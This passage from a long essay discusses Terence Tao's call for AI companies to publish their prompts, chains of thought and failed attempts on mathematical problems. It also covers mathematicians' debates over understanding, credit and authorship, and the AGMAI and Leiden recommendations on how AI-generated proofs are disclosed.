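Publishing methods would help people learn from the solutions. Tao points out in his talk *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI* that people learn from failures as well as successes. The failed attempts in a model's chain of thought could teach readers some of what a proof alone leaves out. Readers would still have to work through the chain of thought, and nobody has shown that people learn as much from a model's failed attempts as from their own.

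Disclosure would not change how fast AI companies solve problems. A company that published every prompt and failure could still solve just as many the following month, and mathematicians would still have to find new ones.

Disclosure would not stop races set off by rumours either. Even if OpenAI had published complete logs on September 8, Buckmaster and Alpöge would still have had to release their papers early. Disclosure might even start more races. A company that reported almost proving a famous conjecture would show its rivals which problem to work on, and its published prompts would give them a head start.

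Reports of failed attempts could make mathematicians more or less secretive. A researcher who learned that current models were nowhere near solving a problem could discuss it more freely, while one who learned that a model had almost solved it would have a stronger reason to keep quiet. To reduce that incentive, companies would have to change which problems they attack and how they treat people already working on them. Mathematicians could also change what they reward. Tao has also argued for such changes in his proposal for a contest for insights, in Tao (2026), and in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that he and 24 other Fields medallists released on September 11.

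### Whether a list of failures would go out of date

An obvious objection is that a published list of failures would soon be useless, because models improve so quickly that a problem listed in March might be solved in June. Tao himself seems to support this objection when he names the speed of change as one reason the boundary is unclear.

His premises also supply most of an answer. Mathematicians want to know the boundary so that they can choose problems, and for that they need to know how fast it is moving as well as where it is. A series of dated lists can show how fast it is moving, which a single list cannot. Suppose a company reported in March that its model had solved 5 of 100 problems in some field, and in June that a newer model had solved 50 of the same 100. An adviser in that field would learn that the models were improving quickly there, even though the March list was out of date.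 An adviser in a field where the count had gone from 5 to 6 would learn that progress was much slower. Without the failures, both advisers would see only announced successes.

Old failures can also show where a problem is hard. If a hundred agents try the standard technique and all get stuck at the same estimate, that estimate is probably the hard part. Knowing this is still useful after a later model gets past the estimate, because it tells people which step needed a new idea. Again, the list needs to include the methods tried, since "unsolved" alone would not identify the estimate.

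The objection still holds for a student who wants a guarantee. A doctorate takes several years, and the technology is changing too fast for a record of what models failed to do this spring to show that a problem will be safe until the student finishes. Even complete openness would not remove that uncertainty.

### Tao's earlier statements and use of AI

Tao was asking for this kind of information long before the Navier–Stokes proof. In July 2025, when AI companies were reporting their models' scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad, he said he would not comment on results whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance. A company that discloses its method only afterwards can report its best run and leave out the rest.

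In a post on January 17, 2026, Tao (2026) described a "strong reporting bias against disclosing negative results" in AI work on open problems. People and companies have little reason to report that their tools made no progress, and reports of failure are less likely to spread on social media. He praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for keeping a public log of both failures and successes when people gave leading language models open problems, including the many posed by Erdős. Based on the log, the true success rate on the Erdős problems was only one or two percent.

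More than 600 of those problems are still open, so that rate implies roughly six to a dozen solutions. Tao called the number of AI contributions impressively large, but noted that most were to easier problems and that the typical Erdős problem was still out of reach. His figure is now old, but it shows how he uses negative results. The failures let him say both that the tools were useful and that people were overestimating them.

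In August, the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) quoted him calling current AI tools "very opaque about their process". By then he was concerned about more than measurement. He said mathematicians had been able to rely on outcomes alone until people found a way to automate outcomes without the process. He argued that a result becomes most useful to engineers and physicists once it reaches the textbooks, and that it cannot get there without the earlier steps. In January he had objected that missing failures made people misjudge AI, and in the September thread he added that they kept mathematicians from knowing what to work on.

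Tao's complaint does not come from hostility to AI. He told Quanta Magazine that 2025 was the year when AI "really started being useful for many different tasks", and in June 2026 the magazine published *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. In March he discussed AI in research with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, at a UCLA event. OpenAI (2026) lists literature searches, code and attempts at proofs among the uses they covered. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe AI as a natural development of the tools people have always made, and argue that it must stay centred on people. Willison quotes an IEEE Spectrum article on Tao's hope for "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines divide up a problem and the machines do most of the technical work. Tao also uses AI to maintain the web page that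 summarizes his views on AI.

Such collaborations would need the information Tao is asking for, because people have to know which parts of a project a model is likely to get right before they can sensibly divide the work with it.

In October Tao put more weight on the goals of research. More than a year earlier, he had planned a Caltech lecture called "Machine Assisted Proof", which he was due to give in May. It was postponed, and he changed it significantly in response to recent events before giving it on October 9 as "Math 2.0". In the slides, he argues that solving problems was a good proxy for the deeper aims of mathematics when proofs were scarce, but is a bad one now that they are abundant. He wants AI to support the mathematical community and the understanding that community produces.

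In the slides, Tao repeats his January complaint about bias, though the models have become much more capable since then. He writes that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved "even with massive computational expenditure", despite the impression given by press releases and social media. To check this claim properly, an outsider would need to know which problems the companies had tried and how much computing power they had used on each.

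## Why other mathematicians share the concern

Three days after Tao's thread, 25 holders of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, released *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao, one of the 25, wrote that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions and that they had skipped a wider consultation because the matter was urgent. By September 16, more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The medallists and the mathematicians who published similar essays write mostly about understanding and credit, and only some of them connect either one to what the companies don't disclose.

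### Problems as a proxy for understanding

The medallists point out that someone who solved a famous problem in the past had almost certainly found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas, ideally until they fitted into a textbook, and a few eventually became tools that everyone uses. Solving the problem was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The medallists fear that companies will solve problems for their own sake, and that a fast enough stream of "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground". Tao has a similar worry about running out of good problems.

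The number of solved problems was never a perfect proxy for mathematical work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem of his own that was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that there should be "something like Theorem 0.5" and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. A count of solved problems would miss that work because nobody had posed the problem.

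The medallists also complain that solutions are often rushed out, with no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite the earlier work behind them. They don't explicitly ask for prompts, chains of thought or a list of failures. They want the mathematical methods isolated, such as the pulses that cancel the singular force in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, whereas Tao wanted to know how the model had arrived at its solutions. OpenAI could answer the complaint about rushing by spending six months on a well-written paper that cites every source, and still publish nothing about how its agents worked.

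The declaration supports Tao indirectly. Before anyone can cite the work a model relied on, they have to find out what it was, and the finished proof may not show this. If solving a problem no longer guarantees a new idea, readers also need another way to tell what the model contributed. But we can't assume that all 7,200 signatories want to read OpenAI's logs.

In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts asks directly for methods. Huiberts argues that mathematicians never needed to describe how they worked, because they all worked in much the same way: they read the literature, went for a walk, talked at a whiteboard and eventually had a strategy. Someone who gets a proof from a language model has used a different method and should describe it, in a section that could easily fill a page. Huiberts compares this to astronomy, where astronomers could not learn about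 the planets without learning about their telescopes. Huiberts applies the standard to colleagues as well as companies, and thinks that many otherwise good AI-assisted papers fall short of it. This partly answers the charge that mathematicians demand more of companies than of each other.

### Technical debt

If nobody explains a model's proof when it comes out, someone has to do it later. Programmers who take a shortcut to finish a program sooner also leave extra work for whoever maintains it, which they call technical debt. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) applies this idea to proofs.

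Henry Cohn, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), begins by arguing that even people who need mathematics for some other purpose need explanations as well as answers. Without some understanding, they are unlikely to ask the question that would help them most. To gain that understanding, they have to question an argument and reconstruct it for themselves, which is why mathematics classes set problems. After making a discovery, the discoverer therefore still has to write it up in a form that others can use, which can take a surprising amount of work, and the community then has to put in an enormous effort to master it.

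When that effort fails, even a correct discovery does little good. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, a claim that links the prime factors of two numbers to those of their sum. Even if the proof is valid, as Cohn assumes for the sake of argument, other mathematicians still haven't fully understood it, so it hasn't had the impact one would hope for.

Mathematicians who publish lists of open problems give away research directions they might have pursued themselves. In exchange, whoever solves one owes the community help in understanding the solution and, where possible, new problems to work on. Cohn had tried for many years to solve the problem whose solution won Maryna Viazovska her Fields Medal. He would have liked to solve it first, but he calls her solution a net win for everyone, himself included, because it opened up many lines of work he could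 contribute to.

A company that takes a problem from such a list and returns a correct but cryptic proof gives little back to the mathematicians who shared it. Current models, Cohn writes, are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions, and often produce "math slop", with elaborate calculations and poorly motivated steps. Human work often goes through a slop stage too, but authors try hard not to leave it there. Anyone who wants to build on the slop has to work through it first, which can be slow and unpleasant. Other mathematicians end up doing this work and get little in return, because the profession gives less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one.

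Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University had made a similar argument a month earlier in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). In his view, a computer can now establish that a proof is correct, but researchers must still do the more demanding work of reading it, repairing it, teaching it and relating it to other mathematics, which takes years. He calls this burden an externality, the economists' term for a cost that one party imposes on others without paying for it. Collas also noticed that OpenAI's August manuscripts named nobody readers could write to, although people had helped prepare them.

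The companies have a stake in this work too. According to Collas, people in the industry report that training on published papers and on the forum MathOverflow gave disappointing results, so companies commissioned new texts from mathematicians. If that is right, models, like students, depend on people explaining mathematics carefully.

Lei and Ren have already rewritten the Navier–Stokes proof, and Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, describes a public repository where volunteers fix missing citations and unclear arguments in the papers OpenAI released in October. Anthropic and OpenAI also give money, tools and computing power to a $15 million programme that the Simons Foundation launched in October to help mathematicians adapt to AI. The programme is useful, but its whole budget is about what the tokens in OpenAI's September effort would have cost at public prices. Torres also points out that the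 two companies are now helping to fund the standards meant to govern their own tools.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) doubt that mathematicians can keep up with AI-generated proofs. In 1979 the two computer scientists argued, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after they have read it, criticized it and absorbed it into their own work. They have limited attention for this. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, and DeMillo and Lipton argue that posting so many is different from submitting them to the community. They call the release "industrial pollution". They also write that flooding the literature guarantees that readers will lose the race to separate good work from noise. That seems too strong, since readers can ignore most of the papers and start with the problems they care about, although many of the manuscripts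 will then never be read, criticized and absorbed in this way.

Cohn's complaint is about current models, and it would be much weaker against a model that wrote like a good textbook author. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich and one of the two respondents in Proofs and Prompts, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay poor at the rest of mathematics. Publishing a model's chain of thought would not necessarily make its proofs easier to understand. It might show readers why an odd-looking step is there, or it might add another thousand pages of low-quality text.

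### Knowing why a theorem holds

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two kinds of proof in *After Math*. A logical proof is a chain of deductions that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to come together because nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first understanding the main ideas, but an AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible.

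De Toffoli and Duede do not think logic matters less. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that William Thurston had a great insight behind a major theorem on three-dimensional spaces but had not published complete proofs. They warned that such a result could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration" because other mathematicians could neither rely on it nor get much credit for finishing it. A certified answer that nobody understands is a different kind of obstacle, since people can rely on it but cannot learn from it.

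By this standard, De Toffoli and Duede conclude, OpenAI had given an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution. They wrote this four days after the announcement, when hardly anyone could have absorbed the 166-page manuscript, and they said only that it was not clear whether it offered the understanding people wanted. Lei and Ren's later work suggests that readers could extract the ideas from it. By De Toffoli and Duede's standard, then, the company's agents and some human readers solved the problem together.

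Guillen (2026) is more hopeful. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, a title taken from Virgil, he describes mathematicians as people who try to understand the causes of things. He wrote most of the essay in August, and it opens by imagining the news that a language model has settled the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. (Both reports had arrived by the end of November.) Guillen thinks this could be "a source of communal pride", though many of his colleagues regard it as a nightmare.

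Guillen's reason comes from an article by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, who describe large models as a social technology that lets people use information others have accumulated. If that is what a model does, then a new idea in its output comes partly from the mathematicians whose work it was trained on, and they can be proud of it. Guillen saw support for this view when Buckmaster gave Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa so much credit for the fluid results. He distinguishes the technology from the large companies' products and their vision of AI.

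Guillen's view gives mathematicians a strong reason to want provenance, although he does not put it that way, because people can only be proud of their part in a result if they can find out that they had one. On understanding, his essay and *After Math* support Tao less than they might seem to, because both mainly call for a readable proof. A reader can know exactly why a theorem is true without knowing how anyone found it. For example, students learn Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, though nobody knows what Euclid tried first.

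### Who gets the credit

Questions of credit depend much more directly on hidden information. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the European Mathematical Society, in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), called the result a milestone and joined in "admiration and celebration". It added that the solution did not "come out of a vacuum" and followed a strategy close to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng, whose papers OpenAI's manuscript by then cited. The society said that questions of authorship and credit still needed answers. Its sharpest criticism was of OpenAI's use of an internal model, which it called "a major problem" for open science and for equal opportunities among researchers.

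The companies have handled authorship differently. OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem lists only "OpenAI" as its author. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the blog had named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. OpenAI's Bubeck then told it that the whole company had achieved the result and that nobody should single out those who came in at the end. Anthropic soon announced its own disproof of the conjecture, and a reader of Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that mathematics now had "Claude" as an author.

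When a paper's title page lists "OpenAI" as the author, readers know who takes responsibility but cannot tell a researcher's idea from a model's. Listing "Claude" identifies the model that produced the argument, but readers still don't know who chose the problem or supplied hints, and a model cannot answer for a mistake. One reader of Computational Complexity suggested that the person who wrote the prompt should be the author, but another replied that, according to the paper, an AI had written it.

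Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which rules out AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) defends the same rule for systems that do research on their own. Pennock also expects the people who use these systems to oversee them carefully, disclose accurately what the systems contributed and answer questions about the work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* also reserves credit and responsibility for humans.

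Some well-known mathematicians refused to sign the Leiden declaration partly for this reason. Michael Harris of Columbia University writes in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, published in Silicon Reckoner, that Timothy Gowers and Thomas Hales both consider an AI the legitimate author of the unit distance counterexample. Gowers imagines a future AI that reads the literature, solves the problems it finds there and formalizes the proofs, and he asks what a human could then take credit for.

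Harris replies that logic cannot settle the matter, because authorship is a convention that communities choose. Particle physicists have chosen several such conventions. In 1988, years before its detector took any measurements, a team at Stanford decided that every physicist in the collaboration would be an author of its physics papers. A team at Fermilab later required twelve hours of work a week for authorship. Mathematicians could make a similar choice, but they have not yet agreed on how to read the rule they already have. In August OpenAI declined to claim human authorship for its ten results. Collas thought this followed the Leiden declaration, while Harris thought OpenAI had drawn the opposite conclusion from it. Collas seems to value the honesty of the refusal, and Harris the principle that authors are human.

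None of these rules would have helped in a case that the number theorist Álvaro Lozano-Robledo described in October. Claude had found new examples in the study of elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation. TheHigherGeometer (2026) quotes him regretting that "someone else had to come in and reverse engineer the examples". That person found that the examples relied on methods developed by Noam Elkies, some of them with Zev Klagsbrun. The mathematics was public and correct, but outsiders still had to work out whose ideas it used. This is probably the clearest example of a company creating extra work for mathematicians by not explaining a method.

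### Mathematicians who disagree

Gowers, a Fields medallist, also declined to sign the September declaration. He had free access to OpenAI's models, sometimes a few days early, but says the company has never paid him. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by writing out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those. He made no progress on the theorem, but the attempt later helped him understand polynomials much better.

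Gowers objects to the claim that understanding is the goal and problem-solving only a means. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. He does not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, another medallist who did not sign, also fits that group. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman most loves solving hard problems before anyone else does. He also worries that the field is in jeopardy.

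Gowers has a good case against the medallists' wording, but it has little bearing on the complaint about secrecy. Someone who cares most about being the first to solve a problem has more reason than most to want to know which problems the companies' models have already tried.

András Juhász, of the University of Oxford, makes a more radical objection in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but insist on running their own experiments because they care most about the understanding they gain. He argues that keeping AI away from mathematical problems harms the public if the problems are important, and that if they are not, the public might ask why it funds the research. He calls a ban that protects a familiar way of working "a form of Luddism" and compares it to a coachman responding to the first cars by praising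 the scenery. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma but not the main theorem.

These are strong arguments against banning AI from mathematics, which some people have proposed, but neither the medallists nor Tao proposed a ban. Juhász says he is not excusing OpenAI's alleged failures of attribution, though he adds that scooping has always been more common than mathematicians admit. His comparison with medicine also supports the complaint. Many countries require drug companies to register clinical trials and report the results, largely so that failed trials do not go unreported. If the goal is to increase public knowledge, as Juhász says, a company works against it by withholding its failures and working methods.

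Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind and the other respondent in Proofs and Prompts, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He notes that mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully understood, and that no individual can understand the whole classification of finite simple groups. Finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge, he says, and nobody misses it now that satellites do it. He adds that if famous problems turn out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power, that would itself be a discovery.

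It would be interesting, but outsiders could confirm it only with records of cost, human help and failures, which companies have been slow to publish. Nguyen's comparison with longitude is also weaker than it looks, because sailors wanted to know where they were and did not much care how they found out, whereas many mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects more generally to asking what "will happen" to mathematics, because the question implies that mathematicians can only watch, when they could decide what they want to happen.

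Other critics think the profession is protecting its own status. Zeilberger (2026), in *Opinion 196*, describes human mathematics as about a hundred "fiefdoms" with a clear pecking order, whose members look down on less prestigious subjects and journals. He welcomes machines that will do all the non-trivial work, and hopes that both the elite and its elitism will disappear. Doğan, who is milder, agrees with the medallists about understanding but notes that universities have rewarded the number of papers for decades. He writes that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

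Doğan is right about the incentives, and some mathematicians who welcome AI agree. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) call the growth of mathematical knowledge through AI "extremely exciting" and want the profession to give up its "ownership culture" of priority and publication lists. They want departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination when hiring. In their view, the old reward system was poor, and mathematicians should still care about understanding.

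Status is a weaker explanation for the protest as a whole. Many people online took it for the usual complaint of a trade facing automation, which Goedecke (2026) calls too dismissive in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*. Solving puzzles brings prestige because outsiders can see that it is hard, while it can take years to tell whether a new concept is any good. The medallists won their prizes under the old system, so they have something to lose, but they are asking people to value the work that brings less prestige. Self-interest is also a poor guide to who holds which view. Gowers leads a group that studies how humans find proofs so that computers can do the same. He says language models have removed one of the group's main motivations, which gave him more reason than most to sign the declaration, but he did not sign it.

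## What mathematicians ask companies to publish

Mathematicians began writing down what they expect of AI companies before Tao posted his thread. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 sets out general rules, mostly for mathematicians. In late September AGMAI, whose members include Gowers, gave companies a detailed list of what to publish with each result.

### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025, around 60 people from ten countries met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, in the Netherlands, to discuss how automation was changing mathematical research. They included mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. A working group of 16 then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which came out on June 2, 2026. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, said in Scientific American's *Mathematicians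 sign declaration to rein in AI use* that he had never known "so much debate for such a short text". The International Mathematical Union, the main global organization for mathematics, endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people signed it.

Most of the declaration concerns what mathematicians should do. The working group asks them to include a section in each paper on the tools and computing resources they used, including language models and proof assistants. It asks reviewers to be equally open if they use AI to judge a paper. It also wants mathematicians to follow the principles of open science as their work depends more on data and software. Only humans should be credited as authors, and they remain responsible for making sure the argument is correct and the citations are complete.

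The working group also recognizes that authors may be unable to trace the source of an idea that came from a model. In that case, they should say so in the paper so that readers know the idea might not be new.

The working group has less to say to companies. It calls on collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of colleagues, and to let employees speak openly about company policy. A company in such a collaboration should presumably describe its model and its use of computing power. But the declaration doesn't specify how much detail to give or mention failed attempts. A company that works without outside mathematicians could also argue that these standards don't apply to it.

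Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, who led the project, told Scientific American that companies often keep key details private. He had in mind the delay in publishing the methods behind Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system. DeepMind announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, and the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal more than a year later.

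### How many mathematicians disclose their own use of AI

Ochigame suggested in Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* that disclosing the use of tools might be the easiest recommendation to follow. Mathematicians have made progress on it, but many papers still have no statement about AI.

*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, by Abrishami at the research group Epoch AI, reports that authors acknowledged using AI in 4% of arXiv mathematics preprints in April 2026 and 25% in August. In 6%, they credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

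De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked by hand every new paper in classical analysis and representation theory over five days in mid-September. Of the 152 papers, 85 had no statement about AI, 53 disclosed using it for the mathematics itself, eight disclosed using it only for such things as language or figures, and six stated that no AI was used. About 40% therefore acknowledged some use of AI, compared with Abrishami's 25% for all of mathematics in August. The difference may come from rapid growth or from the choice of fields.

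De Bie also wrote to every paper's authors, around 300 people, and received 33 replies. Several authors promised to add a statement, but some refused to name the exact model they had used. De Bie thinks a good statement should name the models, identify the sections or lemmas they contributed to, and explain whether the authors used them to explore, prove or review. It should also mention any money or early access an AI company provided.

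Some of the reluctance to disclose AI use is social. *The Disclosure Tax* (2026), from Washington University in St. Louis, describes mathematicians who use AI every day and recommend it to others but hesitate to mention it in a paper because people might judge them. Max Lieblich of the University of Washington, whose essay Torres summarizes, thinks that asking people to "disclose" AI use implies it is shameful. Lieblich would thank an AI that only assists and make one that contributes something substantial a coauthor, which would break the Leiden rule on human authorship.

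Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. He had long thought that disclosure benefits mathematical research, but he came to see it as urgent when he reviewed papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. At least 12 of the 42 papers in his pile were poor and relied heavily on AI. One received good scores from experts who had read only the polished opening pages. Another submission's authors admitted that they had never read it and planned to train their model on the referees' comments.

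SODA already required authors to disclose their use of AI. Kretschmer found the rule so vague that it was "effectively useless", and only a few of the honest authors gave enough detail to help a reviewer. The publisher Springer has told the editors of De Bie's journal that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of the year. This requirement may have the same problem unless Springer specifies what the statements must contain.

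A company could fairly reply to its critics that more than half of the papers in De Bie's sample did not mention AI. Some of those authors probably hadn't used it, but a reader can't tell which ones.

### How OpenAI's request led to AGMAI

On September 21, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had been discussing how best to tell mathematicians, and had approached a few of them about forming an external advisory board. According to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these mathematicians agreed with OpenAI that they would form an independent group instead, and then invited others to join. The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing the new results.

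The nine members are François Charles (École normale supérieure), Camillo De Lellis and Edward Witten (Institute for Advanced Study), Timothy Gowers (Collège de France and Cambridge), Martin Hairer (EPFL and Imperial College London), Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley), Ulrike Tillmann (Oxford), Ravi Vakil (Stanford) and Melanie Matchett Wood (Harvard). They do not all agree about AI. Hairer signed the Fields medallists' declaration and Gowers declined to. Tillmann, a vice president of the International Mathematical Union, wrote the union's endorsement of the Leiden Declaration.

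Many mathematicians suspected that OpenAI controlled the group. Hairer (2026) responded the next day in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writing that the members are unpaid and that nobody else takes part in their discussions. The Institute for Advanced Study provides their technical, legal and communications support. Apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements", they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public or whom they can consult.

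Hairer admits that nine people cannot represent all mathematicians, that companies are free to ignore them, and that companies will try to use their words for publicity. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about how companies release results if they refused to explain how to do it better. Refusing would also have let OpenAI portray them as out-of-touch Luddites. One reader, Jerome Buzzi, objected that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had any interest in doing so.

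Hairer's account largely answers the worry about money and control. AGMAI still depends on OpenAI for information about an internal model, and confidentiality may prevent its members from repeating some of it. But the recommendations are good evidence of independence, since the first is that companies, including the one that sought the advice, should stop what they are doing.

Before writing its recommendations, AGMAI invited comments from mathematicians through an online form and received more than 600 replies in about a week. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on September 29, says that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality may be less than half, and the respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical. The survey was about the situation at the time, when OpenAI had announced many results without giving details,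 but the recommendations cover any AI company whose models are likely to have a significant impact on mathematics.

### The request to stop

Before giving any advice about releasing results, AGMAI asks companies "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", meaning models that the wider scientific community cannot use. It says it does not endorse the practice and wrote the rest of its advice only because companies are doing it anyway.

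If companies followed this request, outsiders could run the models themselves and would need much less of the other information. They would still have to pay, so the terms of access matter. Capucci (2026), summarizing the recommendations on Mastodon, liked AGMAI's remark that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. A mathematician with an unfinished project could then use a model as strong as the one a company might use to finish it first, but probably couldn't run 10,000 copies at once.

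Companies need to test models before release so they know what they are selling. Hard mathematics is a convenient test because computers can check the answers. If AGMAI uses "advanced" to mean unsolved problems, companies could still test models on sets like First Proof, whose authors already had solutions, without taking an open problem away from anyone.

Despite the opening request, some readers may take the detailed advice that follows it as permission to continue. A week later, OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the advice and that it was important to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central premise.

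### The record AGMAI wants for each result

AGMAI's advice depends on whether anyone understands the proof. A mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it should follow the usual customs of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. The more detailed requests apply when the people who prompted the model do not understand its output.

For each such result, AGMAI wants the company to publish five things.

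With **the model's name**, readers can find out whether the same model is available to them and compare its results across problems. The name of an internal model is less helpful, especially if the company changes versions partway through, as OpenAI did during the Navier–Stokes effort. Readers would then need to know which version found the main idea.

If a company publishes its prompts, readers can check whether someone gave the model a hint, an unpublished lemma or a method to try. They can also give the same prompts to a public model. If it solves the problem too, the result depended less on the internal model's abilities than it seemed to. AGMAI does not specify whether "the prompts used" include those that agents write for each other. In a large effort, the first prompt may contain only the problem, and most of the useful suggestions may appear in later ones.

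Mathematicians ask a company to publish the model's chain of thought, which it may summarize. The chain of thought can show where the main idea first appeared and which approaches the model abandoned, but a summary can leave out the step a reader most wants to see.

Mathematicians ask companies to publish how long the model worked on the problem. Readers can use this to judge how hard the problem was for the model, but only if they also know how many agents were working. Ten thousand agents do as much computing in an hour as one agent does in over a year. OpenAI's figure of 88 hours for Navier–Stokes would be very misleading without the number of agents, which the company also published.

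Mathematicians ask companies to publish **the estimated cost of computation**. From this they can tell whether a university could have made the same attempt and whether rivals could soon try similar problems cheaply. But the cost of a successful run can be misleading on its own. If a company spends $1,000 on each of 100 problems and solves five, it has spent $20,000 per solution, which readers can calculate only if they also know about the 95 failures.

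AGMAI also "strongly" encourages companies to release material such as the model's original output, before anyone rewrote it as a paper. Readers could compare the output with the paper to see whether the rewriting changed the argument or added the motivation.

Separating proofs that someone understands from proofs that nobody does makes sense if the aim is human understanding, but it does not fully serve Tao's purposes. If an employee spent a month studying a model's proof and came to understand it completely, AGMAI's advice would allow the employee to publish it in the traditional way, which does not require authors to publish prompts or failures. Readers would get a better paper but might learn no more about what the model can do. A disclosure section like the one the Leiden Declaration recommends would provide some of the missing information, as would a sufficiently detailed journal rule.

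### Failures and the choice of problems

AGMAI asks companies to document exactly how AI came to be used on each problem they solve. For example, an employee might have chosen a question from their own field, a model might have worked through a public list, or the company might have heard that somebody else was close to a solution. These histories would affect how readers judge the model and the company's conduct. OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes effort, which includes the rumour that prompted it, is roughly the kind of explanation AGMAI asks for.

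When a company releases many results at once, AGMAI wants a further document that lists them all, describes how the company chose the problems, and states how many others "of comparable difficulty" the models tried and failed to solve. This request comes closest to what Tao asked for three weeks earlier. Readers can use the count to calculate a success rate instead of guessing from the announced successes. Knowing how the company chose the problems helps them judge whether the rate applies to mathematics generally or only to problems that suited the model.

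The phrase "of comparable difficulty" lets companies decide which failures to count. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems and solves 100. If the company decides that only 200 of the 900 failures were comparable, its reported success rate rises from one in ten to one in three. People can disagree in good faith about which problems are comparable, particularly now that a problem's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. A company could avoid the argument by reporting every attempt and explaining how it grouped them.

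AGMAI also asks only how many problems the models failed on, not which ones. The number would be enough to correct an inflated impression of AI, the concern Tao raised in January, but it would be of little use to an adviser who wants to know whether a model has already attempted a student's problem. However, publishing only the number would avoid showing rival companies which problems to try next. AGMAI doesn't say whether this trade-off influenced its request.

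The request to report failures also applies only when a company releases many results together. After a single famous success, the company would have to explain how it came to try that problem but not how it did on others. A company that tried 500 problems and solved none would have nothing to release and so would not have to report anything. To capture those failures, companies would have to announce problems before attempting them or publish results at regular intervals whether or not they had solved anything, and AGMAI asks for neither.

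### Citations, readable proofs and repositories

AGMAI wants companies to do much of the cleanup that Cohn described as technical debt. It asks them to search the literature thoroughly and cite the papers that first introduced the ideas in a proof, even if the model found those ideas independently. This avoids disputes over where a model got an idea, which are often impossible to resolve. When Miller complained that the August sphere-packing proof depended on an argument he had already published, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the model had learned it from his paper. Under AGMAI's rule, OpenAI would have to cite him in either case. The citation would let readers check which ideas were old, but it wouldn't show how the model got them.

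AGMAI also says companies should prompt a model to turn each proof into something like an ordinary mathematical paper, so that specialists can follow the argument and look for its main ideas. It accepts that today's models may not cite or explain as well as good human authors, but says companies should still do their best and pay mathematicians to do the rest.

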